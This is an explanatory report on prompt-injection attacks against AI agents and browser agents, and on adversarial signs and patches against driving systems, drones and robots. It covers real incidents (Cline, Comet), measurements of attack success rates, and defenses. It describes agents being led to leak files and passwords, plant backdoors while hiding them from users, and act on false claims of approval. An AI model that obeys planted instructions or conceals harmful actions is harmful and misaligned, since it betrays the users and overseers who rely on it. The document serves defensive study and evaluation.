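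The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on February 9. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes. By then, someone else had probably used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted problem report from January 27 that contained an injection. He concluded that an unknown person had found Khan's tests in a public copy of the project and reused them.

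When Cline replaced its publishing keys, it also deleted the wrong key for npm, a service from which developers install software, and left the exposed one active. A management page showed no active keys, so Cline believed the exposed key had been deleted. On February 17, someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. This is plausible because, according to a report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. But fewer machines may have been affected, because automated systems and individual developers can download the same package repeatedly.

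Cline found that nobody had accessed user data and that the rest of the program was unchanged, and it called the actual effect on users low. Bargury considered the incident as severe as an incident can be, which makes more sense as a judgment of what could have happened. The same key would have allowed the intruder to publish a program that stole passwords from every computer that installed it. The damage was small largely because the intruder chose to add something harmless.

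Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. Bargury found that the same GitHub account had also targeted a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for security researchers. He thinks the evidence fits a research demonstration better than a criminal campaign. But unlike in the Supabase demonstration, the intruder installed software on other people's machines without their permission.

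Cline said that future automation of this kind would have read-only access and no ability to run commands. It also stopped using shared storage in jobs that handle publishing keys and replaced long-lived npm keys with a system that ties each release to a particular build. When it replaces a key, it now has to check that the old one no longer works. Most of these changes have nothing to do with AI and would also limit an intruder who got in some other way.

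### A browser agent with the user's logins

A browser agent can use any website where the user is logged in, so it may have most of the permissions in the table above even if no one granted them individually. Ordinary browsers limit the danger from hostile sites with the same-origin policy, which generally stops one website from reading another's data. A browser agent can get around this policy because it reads both sites itself. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browser agents and found that in four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites.

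An attack on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, also reached files on the user's own computer. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the attacker only had to send the victim an ordinary-looking calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent opened local files and sent their contents to an outside website. In one version, Comet displayed a warning after the data had left, and in another it worked in the background and gave no warning.

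The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Zenity had also used Comet to take over an account with 1Password, a password manager. The agent could do this because the user's vault was unlocked in the browser. One invitation could therefore expose every password in the vault, which may include those for a person's bank, employer and email.

Zenity reported the file access to Perplexity on October 22, 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and changed the browser's code so that the agent couldn't open local files. Zenity confirmed on February 13, 2026, that the change worked. The fix is strong because it doesn't rely on the model to recognize an attack. The protection for passwords was weaker. The Decoder noted that users had to switch on some of the fixes from Perplexity and 1Password themselves, and that the default settings still left users exposed.

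The attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome are harder to prevent this way. A browser agent can do most of its work without opening local files, but it can't book a trip or answer mail without reading websites and acting on them. OpenAI received Zenity's report on Atlas in January 2026 and has acknowledged it, while Anthropic classified the reports on its extension as "informative". Neither company had fixed the problems when SecurityWeek published its article.

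*AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) describes a test by the security firm LayerX in which all six browser agents leaked data. Most of the vendors hadn't fixed the flaw by the end of June. In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). The problem therefore affects more than one product, but security companies choose which attacks to publish, so these results don't show how often an attack would work in ordinary use.

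### Demonstrations, attempts and crimes

Researchers demonstrated the Supabase and Comet attacks on systems they had set up for the purpose. These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not whether criminals are doing it, so investigators have searched the public web for planted instructions.

Google ran one of the largest searches for prompt injections, using an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. It searched the pages for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. Google found that many of the matches were harmless because they came from research papers and security articles that quote injections to explain them. The cybersecurity team Unit 42 begins its own report on injections with a notice telling AI systems not to follow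 the commands quoted in it.

According to SecurityWeek, the genuine injections included pranks, helpful guidance, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search results, and some malicious attacks. Google, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Some pages tried to make an agent delete every file on its user's computer, a kind of damage the lethal trifecta doesn't cover. Google thought these simple attempts were unlikely to succeed.

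The 32% increase means there were more malicious pages, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The search could also miss attacks that didn't resemble known patterns. It left out social media, where one of the Atlas demonstrations began, and it used an archive of public pages, which can't include private email or calendar invitations.

Later findings give clearer evidence of a financial motive. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), published in August, reports that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. A hidden request for money proves that somebody attempted theft, but proving that the theft succeeded would also require evidence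 that an agent made the payment.

Other real attempts target AI filters instead of agents with access to accounts. Unit 42 found a case of someone using an injection to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes programs, discovered in March 2026, that contained text intended to mislead the company's own AI screening. These attackers only needed the model to approve something harmful that would then reach people, without using any tools.

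Criminals also use AI agents of their own, which is a different problem from prompt injection. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports the security company Gambit's findings about attackers who used models including Claude and DeepSeek to break into systems. The attackers controlled these agents from the start, so restricting the victims' agents wouldn't have protected the stolen card records.

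The low cost of those attacks may be one reason hijacking isn't more common. A criminal who can spend $25 to search a target for weaknesses has less need to plant text and wait for an agent to read it. Some hijacks may also go unnoticed, because a hijacked agent uses its owner's login and the records can look like the owner's normal work. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Without the input, an investigator may see that an agent sent a file but not that a stranger's text caused it to.

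## How often attacks on agents succeed, and what the rate leaves out

Hijacks can go unnoticed, so most evidence about how often attacks on agents succeed comes from tests, where researchers know which inputs are hostile and can see what the agent did. The attack success rate they report depends heavily on how they set up the test. Published rates for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, range from 0% to 100%.

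### A competition with 464 attackers

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on a public competition that offered $40,000 in prizes for hijacking agents. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 had the agent call tools for work such as shopping, finance or home automation, 15 had it work on software, and eight had it operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The attacker had to make the agent take one particular harmful action, usually close to what it was already doing, such as adding a backdoor to a program while fixing a bug in it.

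In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model confirmed that the agent's reply hid it from the user. Contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools (4.8%), followed by agents controlling a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded most often when it was controlling a screen.

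The published success rate depends on choices about both its numerator and its denominator. Contestants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about 68,000. Dividing successes by submissions instead of attempts would give 12.8%, four times the published rate. The published rate is closer to how often a single attempt works, because the higher rate excludes attempts that contestants chose not to submit.

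The success rate also leaves out attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but didn't hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 hid it in only about a quarter of cases, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its 0.5% success rate. The uncounted cases matter most when the user can't undo the damage, as with a stolen password.

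An average over attempts is also a poor guide to the risk in any one scenario. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. The 0.5% average offers little reassurance to a company whose product resembles one of those 13 scenarios.

The average also doesn't describe attackers who copy an attack that already works, and who therefore start with much better odds than a typical contestant had. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

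A few skilled contestants made a large share of the successful attacks, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so comparing them is now more useful than the rates themselves.

### A live machine

The competition's agents worked in prepared conversations, often with simulated tools. For LivePI, published in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues installed OpenClaw on a real server with working test email and chat accounts, web access, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They ran 169 attacks against each of five models. The attacks had five goals, including forwarding a summary of private mail, turning off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency.

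An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the harmful result occurred. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked sent mail, transaction records or machine settings when the attack's goal would leave a trace there. Attackers succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least resistant, but success rates varied more by channel than by model.

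| Channel | Cases per model | Lowest rate among the five models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| File on the machine | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public web page | 50 | 0% | 20% |

Of the 18 attacks that worked against Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. Without those, the attack success rate would have been about 2%. OpenClaw gave group messages the same role as the user's own messages. A simulation that delivers every attack as a tool result would have missed this fault, because it is in the software around the model. Realistic conditions raised the rate here by including a mistake that agent developers actually make.

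The gap between the two studies can't all be attributed to realism. LivePI tested different models and didn't require the agent to hide anything. Its attacks were finished templates, whereas the competition's rate includes every clumsy first try. But unlike the contestants, LivePI's attackers couldn't revise an attack after it failed.

LivePI's totals also depend on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel. Email, files and web pages got 50 each because ten ways of presenting the malicious request suited them, while each chat service got five because only one did. An agent used mainly in group chats would face an attack success rate much nearer 100% than 10.7%. Zhao and colleagues also note that they didn't repeat runs, so some of the smaller differences between models may be chance.

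### Rates that developers publish

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for its models, broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The figures below come from its system cards, as reported by VentureBeat, *Prompt Injection Robustness* (Digital Applied, 2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
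|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 80.4%, or 7.4% with safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Screen control, one attempt | 0.4% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 0.7%, or 0% with safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
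| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The improvement during 2026 is large. On the same browser test, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in four cases out of five and against Mythos Preview in one out of 148. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests was in resistance to prompt injection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, finds a further improvement. But it also reports that Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorization it can't verify. This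 is worrying in an agent, because a common kind of injection is a false claim that somebody has already approved the action.

The rows don't all use the same unit. The success rate can be low per attempt but high per scenario, as in the coding tests of Opus 5 described earlier. In an earlier post about its browser agent, Anthropic explained that it gives an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counts only the attacks the model encounters when calculating the rate. A hostile page that the agent never opens therefore doesn't count as an attack it resisted.

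Comparing rows from different system cards is also risky. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 0% of the time over 200 attempts in one coding test, while those on its successor, Opus 4.8, succeeded 2.09% of the time in another. The newer model may be easier to attack, but it seems at least as likely that its test was harder. Safeguards help unevenly. They stopped most of the attacks that otherwise succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the browser, but only about a quarter of those that succeeded in 200 attempts when the model was controlling a screen.

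### Attacks designed around a defense

Developers might eventually be able to rely on model training if it keeps lowering these rates. The best evidence against relying on it comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues. As mentioned earlier, they designed attacks around twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defenses had reported nearly perfect scores, but the attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

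The result shows that a rate near zero on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of security. It doesn't show that every future defense will fail, and newer methods have done better.

One common method, used by the SecAlign family of defenses, trains a model to prefer replies that do the user's task over replies that obey an injection. This can also make the model reluctant to follow legitimate directions in tool results. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model that had permission to change a password and only needed to look up a verification code, but stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training had repeatedly punished acting on directions in tool results and had seldom rewarded acting on legitimate ones.

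Dhouib and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, starts with a frozen copy of the model. This copy generates tasks, solves them, and writes injections to plant in the tool results. A second copy reads the results with the injections included and learns to predict the same next words that the frozen copy produced without them. If this works, the model behaves as though the injections weren't there but still acts on legitimate directions, because the frozen copy did.

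The tests ran on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The table gives results for Gemma, a small open model, and includes PromptGuard 2, a filter that scans text for injections before the model reads it.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Tasks finished with no attack | Tasks finished under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
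| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

The last two rows have the same attack success rate. The other columns show why a developer would prefer RAISED, and they reveal when an agent is hard to hijack only because it stops working at the first sign of trouble. More training can also damage a model in ways that an injection test doesn't measure. When the researchers trained a different model with SecAlign++ for twice as long, attack success fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a basic programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

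All of these attacks were written without reference to the defended model, and Nasr and colleagues showed that testing this way is misleading. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that learns from its earlier attempts. It failed every time against most of the defended models, so it had no successes to learn from. They don't count this as proof of security, since a better attacker might have succeeded. They also haven't tested the method on the largest models.

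A study from November 2026 included attackers that adapt. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH retrained two versions of a small model, each on attacks collected by a different automated tool. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The version trained on the larger collection was weaker. At worst, new attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. The test was small, but the larger collection produced the weaker version in three of the four setups they tried.

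The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection taught the model little that was new. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding different techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers could still get past the defense by rewriting their text over about 250 tries, succeeding on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The team chose those tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an undefended model on them, so 10% isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

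Training can therefore make attacks succeed much less often without making a model safe to trust with something irreplaceable. How much the lower success rate helps depends on whether software outside the model lets the operator notice and block an attacker before the 250th try.

### The channel under test

An attack's success rate on one channel may also fail to predict its success rate on another, even if the attacker uses the same words. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on the AgentDojo tasks, changing only where the attacker's text appeared. It was either in a tool's result, where most tests put it, or in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding which tool to call.

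Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time when placed in tool results and 74.6% of the time when placed in tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% in tool results and 6.8% in tool descriptions. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was safer on one channel was less safe on the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen in about 39 pairs. Scores on tool results are therefore almost useless for predicting which model is safer against a hostile tool description.

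Only a few models had large increases. Across the 13 models, testing only tool results understated the worse of the two rates by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4. To plant a hostile description, an attacker must supply or alter the tool itself, which is harder than sending an email. The risk is more realistic for people who connect tools from many makers through MCP than for a company that writes its own.

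How well a defense works can also depend on where the attack is placed. Repeating the user's request after each tool result protected models fairly well against attacks in tool results but much less well against attacks in tool descriptions. A developer who tested only attacks in tool results would therefore have overestimated the defense.

### What counts as a success

Automatic scoring can miss attacks that worked. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, detected leaks by searching the model's output for an exact secret string. This method gives no false alarms, but they point out that it misses paraphrased secrets, so a score of zero doesn't prove that nothing leaked. A checker that looks only at the final outcome will also record resistance when an agent runs out of tokens halfway through obeying an attacker, or isn't capable enough to finish the attacker's task.

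Even a checker that makes no errors gives every successful attack the same one point. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, getting an agent to mark an important email as read counted as much as getting it to plant a backdoor in a company's software. Two models can therefore have the same total even if one mostly makes the first mistake and the other mostly makes the second.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, offers one way to separate outcomes. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, was testing a defense that doesn't retrain the model. It subtracts a fixed pattern from the model's internal activity wherever the model reads a tool result, to make planted text seem less like an instruction. He put the possible outcomes in order of severity:

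1. The agent calls a tool the attacker chose, with content the attacker chose. A user asks for a summary of their mail, and the agent sends a message to a stranger.
2. The agent calls the right tool but puts the attacker's content into it. It pays a bill, as the user asked, but with a false amount.
3. Some of the attacker's text ends up in a legitimate call that the attacker wasn't aiming at. Russinovich records this but doesn't count it as a compromise.

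Measuring the outcomes separately exposed a weakness that a single rate would have hidden. On AgentDojo, the defense cut the compromise rate on five open models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. Russinovich then searched for wordings that would get past the defense on one of those models. The model called an attacker's tool in only 3 of 18 cases, but it put altered content into a legitimate call in 13 of 18. The most effective wordings were bland corrections that hardly read as orders, and an attacker who puts a false figure on a bill doesn't need to word it as an order at all.

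Attacks succeeded against a version of SecAlign in only one of the 18 altered-content cases, so training seems to help with this problem where adjusting the model's activity doesn't. The comparison may overstate SecAlign's advantage, because its training included the same families of wording.

Russinovich orders his categories by how much control the attacker gains, which is not quite the same as how much damage follows. An agent that calls an unwanted tool to send a stranger a lunch menu falls in his worst category, while one that makes an authorized $80,000 payment with a wrong account number falls only in his second. The categories help a developer find which defense is failing, but an operator deciding which agent to buy needs to know the losses.

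### Two agents ranked by harm

Suppose an attack can end in several outcomes. If r is the share of attacks that end in outcome k, and L is the average loss when that happens, the expected loss per attack is

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_k r_k L_k$$

The attack success rate is what this formula gives if every L equals 1.

In an invented test, an operator runs the same 1,000 attacks against two agents that have the same tools.

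| Outcome | Loss each time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important email misfiled | $5 | 75 | 6 |
| Payment sent with an altered amount | $2,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Password sent to a stranger | $10,000 | 0 | 12 |
| Attack success rate | | 8% | 2% |
| Total loss | | $10,375 | $124,030 |

Attacks succeed against B a quarter as often as against A, but the total loss from B is about twelve times as large, because most of A's failures do little harm, while B leaks passwords.

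B is worse whenever a stolen password costs more than about $530, so the operator can reach this conclusion without an accurate price. B is the better choice if the company's accounts all require a second login step and a stolen password is nearly worthless.

The rates of rare outcomes are harder to estimate. None of 1,000 attacks got a password out of A, but if the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, A's losses would rise by $30,000 per 1,000 attacks but stay well below B's. With only 100 attempts and no leaked password, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and the operator couldn't tell which agent was safer.

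The counts also depend on what the attackers in the test were trying to do. Criminals have little reason to misfile someone's email, so real attacks would probably target passwords and payments much more often than this test did. An operator can account for this by measuring attack success separately for each goal and weighting each result by how often attackers are likely to pursue that goal. LivePI and the competition both assign each attack a specific goal, so their data could support this, but their headline rates average over the goals.

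## Vehicles, drones and robots

A car or a robot does harm through its weight and speed. It also takes new pictures as it moves, which may correct or worsen an earlier mistake. A test that shows a model one altered picture at a time misses both effects.

### From camera to motion

Many driving systems split the work among several programs, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues group into perception, localization, planning and control. Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign, and its camera takes 20 pictures a second. In each picture, a detector draws a labeled box around every object it recognizes. A tracker links the boxes from one picture to the next, so the system records one sign in one place instead of 20 separate sightings a second. A planner uses these records and the car's position to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

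The tracker makes the system less sensitive to single errors. With settings from Apollo, driving software made by the Chinese company Baidu, it starts a record after the detector has found an object in four pictures in a row and deletes the record after six misses in a row. An attacker who wants to hide a sign has to keep the detector from finding it over a stretch of road, and that stretch has to come before the point where the car must start braking. A car traveling at speed v and slowing at a steady rate a needs a distance of

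$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking hard, at 6 m/s², takes about 15 meters to stop from 30 mph and about 20 meters from 35 mph. Gentler braking, at 3.4 m/s², increases the distance from 35 mph to about 36 meters. What the detector finds after the car passes the point where it must start braking makes little difference, because a car that has missed the stop sign can no longer stop in time, and one that has registered it is already slowing down.

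### Stickers on a stop sign

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that printed stickers on a real stop sign could hide it from an object detector. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time outdoors at distances of up to 30 feet. Against detectors it wasn't designed for, the rate was 18.9%. The researchers didn't test their stickers on any commercial car's software, though news stories about such research warned that stickers could confuse self-driving cars. A car traveling at 25 mph needs more than 30 feet (about 9 meters) to stop, even with hard braking, so the test covered a stretch of road where the car should already have been slowing down.

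Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether such attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs altered by the most effective published attacks on four detectors, filmed each sign from the driving lane at distances from 45 meters down to 4, and measured how often the detector found it. Then they fed detections at these rates to a simulated car on a map of San Francisco. The car's other software tracked, planned and braked as usual.

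The attacks hid the stop sign between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances. The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. At speeds where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign, no attack made it cross the stop line, because the tracker had always registered the sign before the car had to brake. In one case, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of pictures taken from 15 to 20 meters away, just before a car driving at 30 mph has to brake.

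The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It comes from an old detector that couldn't find even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 meters away, and the average counts every miss beyond that distance as a success for the attack. Averaged the same way, the detector's miss rate for an ordinary sign is about 66%. Between 10 and 20 meters, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

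But the simulated car's safety depended on its settings. When Wang and colleagues made it brake gently from 35 mph, one of the published attacks caused violations in up to half of the runs, depending on the tracker, but it caused none when the car braked hard. This fits the formula above, since gentle braking adds about 16 meters to the distance at which the car must detect the sign. Attacks that the team designed around the whole vehicle also caused stop-sign violations.

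Pedestrians may also be at more risk than the stop-sign result suggests. In the same simulator, a published attack that hides a person from the detector made the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. The rate ranged from zero at 25 mph with the two newer detectors to 100% at 30 and 35 mph with the oldest.

### Four commercial cars

Outsiders usually can't inspect the software in a commercial car, so an attacker has to design a sign against a different model and hope that it also fools the car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), a team that overlapped with the earlier one, tested such signs on four 2023 or 2024 model-year cars from top-selling brands in the United States. They designed each of three published attacks against two public detectors and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Only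 one car recognized both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the attacks were also tested on models they weren't designed for. The other two combinations succeeded in every run. Both attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, but neither hid the speed limit sign from it. In the original papers, these two attacks had succeeded 18.9% and 46.1% of the time on unfamiliar models, so this car was easier to fool than the research models. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

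Three of the four cars resisted every attack, but two of the six attacks on the fourth car's stop-sign recognition worked every time. The 6.67% average success rate therefore understates the risk to people who drive that model.

The test was also limited to 5 mph, the maximum on the rooftop parking structure the researchers used, and to three runs of each combination. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that work occasionally. The team judged success by whether the car displayed the sign correctly, not whether it stopped. In some cars the display only informs the driver, who can still see the real sign.

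### How remembering a sign helps and hurts

To find out why so many attacks had failed, the team showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place, whereas ordinary tracking keeps an object for about three seconds at most.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect it. A false sign has to fool the car only once. If there are m such moments and the attack works at each one with an independent probability p, then

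$$P(\text{hide}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

The table gives the results for ten moments.

| Chance of fooling the car at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |

Remembering signs makes a car less likely to miss real ones, but it also makes false ones more dangerous. If the car reacts to signs automatically, a false stop sign shown for only a second might make it brake hard in front of following traffic.

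The table exaggerates the difference between hiding and false signs, because the ten moments are no more independent than repeated attacks on an agent. If an attack either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, a 90% chance at each would give a 90% chance overall for both kinds of attack. Real attacks probably fall between that case and full independence.

Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to outdoor measurements of published attacks. One attack hid the sign in an average of 56.8% of pictures, but they estimated that it would defeat a car with sign memory only 6.6% of the time. Another hid the sign in 87.1% of pictures, and its estimated success against such a car was 45.1%. The team behind the second attack had also designed a false sign, which fooled the detector in only about a third as many pictures. Its estimated success against a car with memory was 87.6%, the highest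 of the three, so ranking the attacks by single pictures would have wrongly put it last.

Speed also affects how often a hiding attack succeeds, because a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. A car covers 50 meters in about 22 seconds at 5 mph and in about three seconds at 35 mph. If the car gets one independent chance per second to detect the sign, and the attack prevents detection 90% of the time, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 73% of the time at 35 mph. The rooftop test may therefore have understated how well hiding attacks work in ordinary driving.

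Memory also doesn't explain all the failures. One car resisted all six attacks even though it didn't remember stop signs, while the car that failed twice did remember them. The team couldn't examine the models in these cars, which probably differ from the research models in other ways that matter.

Manufacturers haven't always accepted that responding to false signs is a flaw in their products. *Phantom Menace* quotes two companies' replies to a study in which researchers projected false signs. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, answered that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because its system had seen an image of a sign and recognized it. Tesla declined to comment on how a car behaves after someone has switched on an experimental stop-sign feature. Mobileye's answer is reasonable for a detector, which labels what it sees, but less convincing for a car,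 which also has to check that the sign is real before acting on it.

### Models that drive from camera to steering

Newer driving systems often replace the separate detector, tracker and planner with an end-to-end model, which turns sensor readings directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. These systems may have no separate record of a stop sign for engineers to protect or check, so researchers have to measure how the car drives instead.

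*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1.1-kilometer simulated route with heavy traffic. The attacks altered the camera images rather than road signs. One imitated the blur that sound waves can cause in a camera, another added colored stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, and a third added false objects. The cars' other sensors worked normally.

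Each drive's score was the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every picture cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring only one picture in 11, or about two a second, reduced Transfuser's score to 36, while Interfuser scored 70.

Sahu and colleagues credit the smaller losses to Interfuser's safety controller, which restricts the commands the car can carry out. The same caution made Interfuser so slow that, even without an attack, it ran out of time before finishing the route. The results come from only one route. Under several of the weaker attacks, Interfuser completed the route and scored higher than without an attack, which suggests that chance had a large effect on individual scores.

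The driving score is also a poor measure of severity. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and running a stop sign by 0.8. Running three stop signs without hitting anyone lowers the score almost as much as hitting one pedestrian, because 0.8³ is 0.512.

*Off the Rails* (2026) describes tests of patches that an attacker could place in front of a car to disrupt planners that generate possible paths and score them. On one recorded drive, the collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of the planners and from 8.3% to 25% for a third. These percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth, so the drive may have included only about a dozen test situations, with two extra collisions for each planner. The patches never made a car leave the road or drive the wrong way.

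A much larger set of drives provides better evidence. In those drives, a planner called DiffusionDrive came within a dangerously short time of a collision in 22.8% of cases with the patch and 4.9% without it. A car that comes this close may still avoid a crash.

### Written signs that misdirect cars and drones

Some experimental vehicles decide what to do using a general model that understands both pictures and text. They are vulnerable to prompt injection through the camera, since the model may treat any writing in view as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on several such systems. The table gives the results, which are for GPT-4o where tests were scored on the model's answers.

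| System | Error the sign was meant to cause | How the researchers scored it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Unsafe driving command | Model's answer | 81.8% |
| Drone searching for a car | Choosing the wrong car | Model's answer | 92.0% |
| Drone choosing a landing site | Choosing an unsafe roof | Model's answer | 72.8% |
| Drone in simulated flight | Landing on an unsafe roof | Where it landed | 92% |
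| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | Command to drive into it | Model's answer | 87.8% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the obstacle | Command to drive into it | Model's answer | 92.5% |

Only the simulated drone flights measured what a machine did. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of flights when that roof had a sign. The robot-car tests used photographs from a real camera, which adds distortion and uneven light, but the researchers scored the model's commands rather than counting collisions. A separate obstacle sensor that could stop the car might have prevented a crash in every case.

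The signs worked less well against InternVL, an open model. In the robot-car test, InternVL gave the dangerous command 54% of the time with the sign on the obstacle and 42% of the time with the sign beside it. It was also less reliable when no sign was present, giving that command 17% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

In one of the robot-car tests, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think driving forward was safe. A designer can't assume that a model that correctly describes a danger will avoid it.

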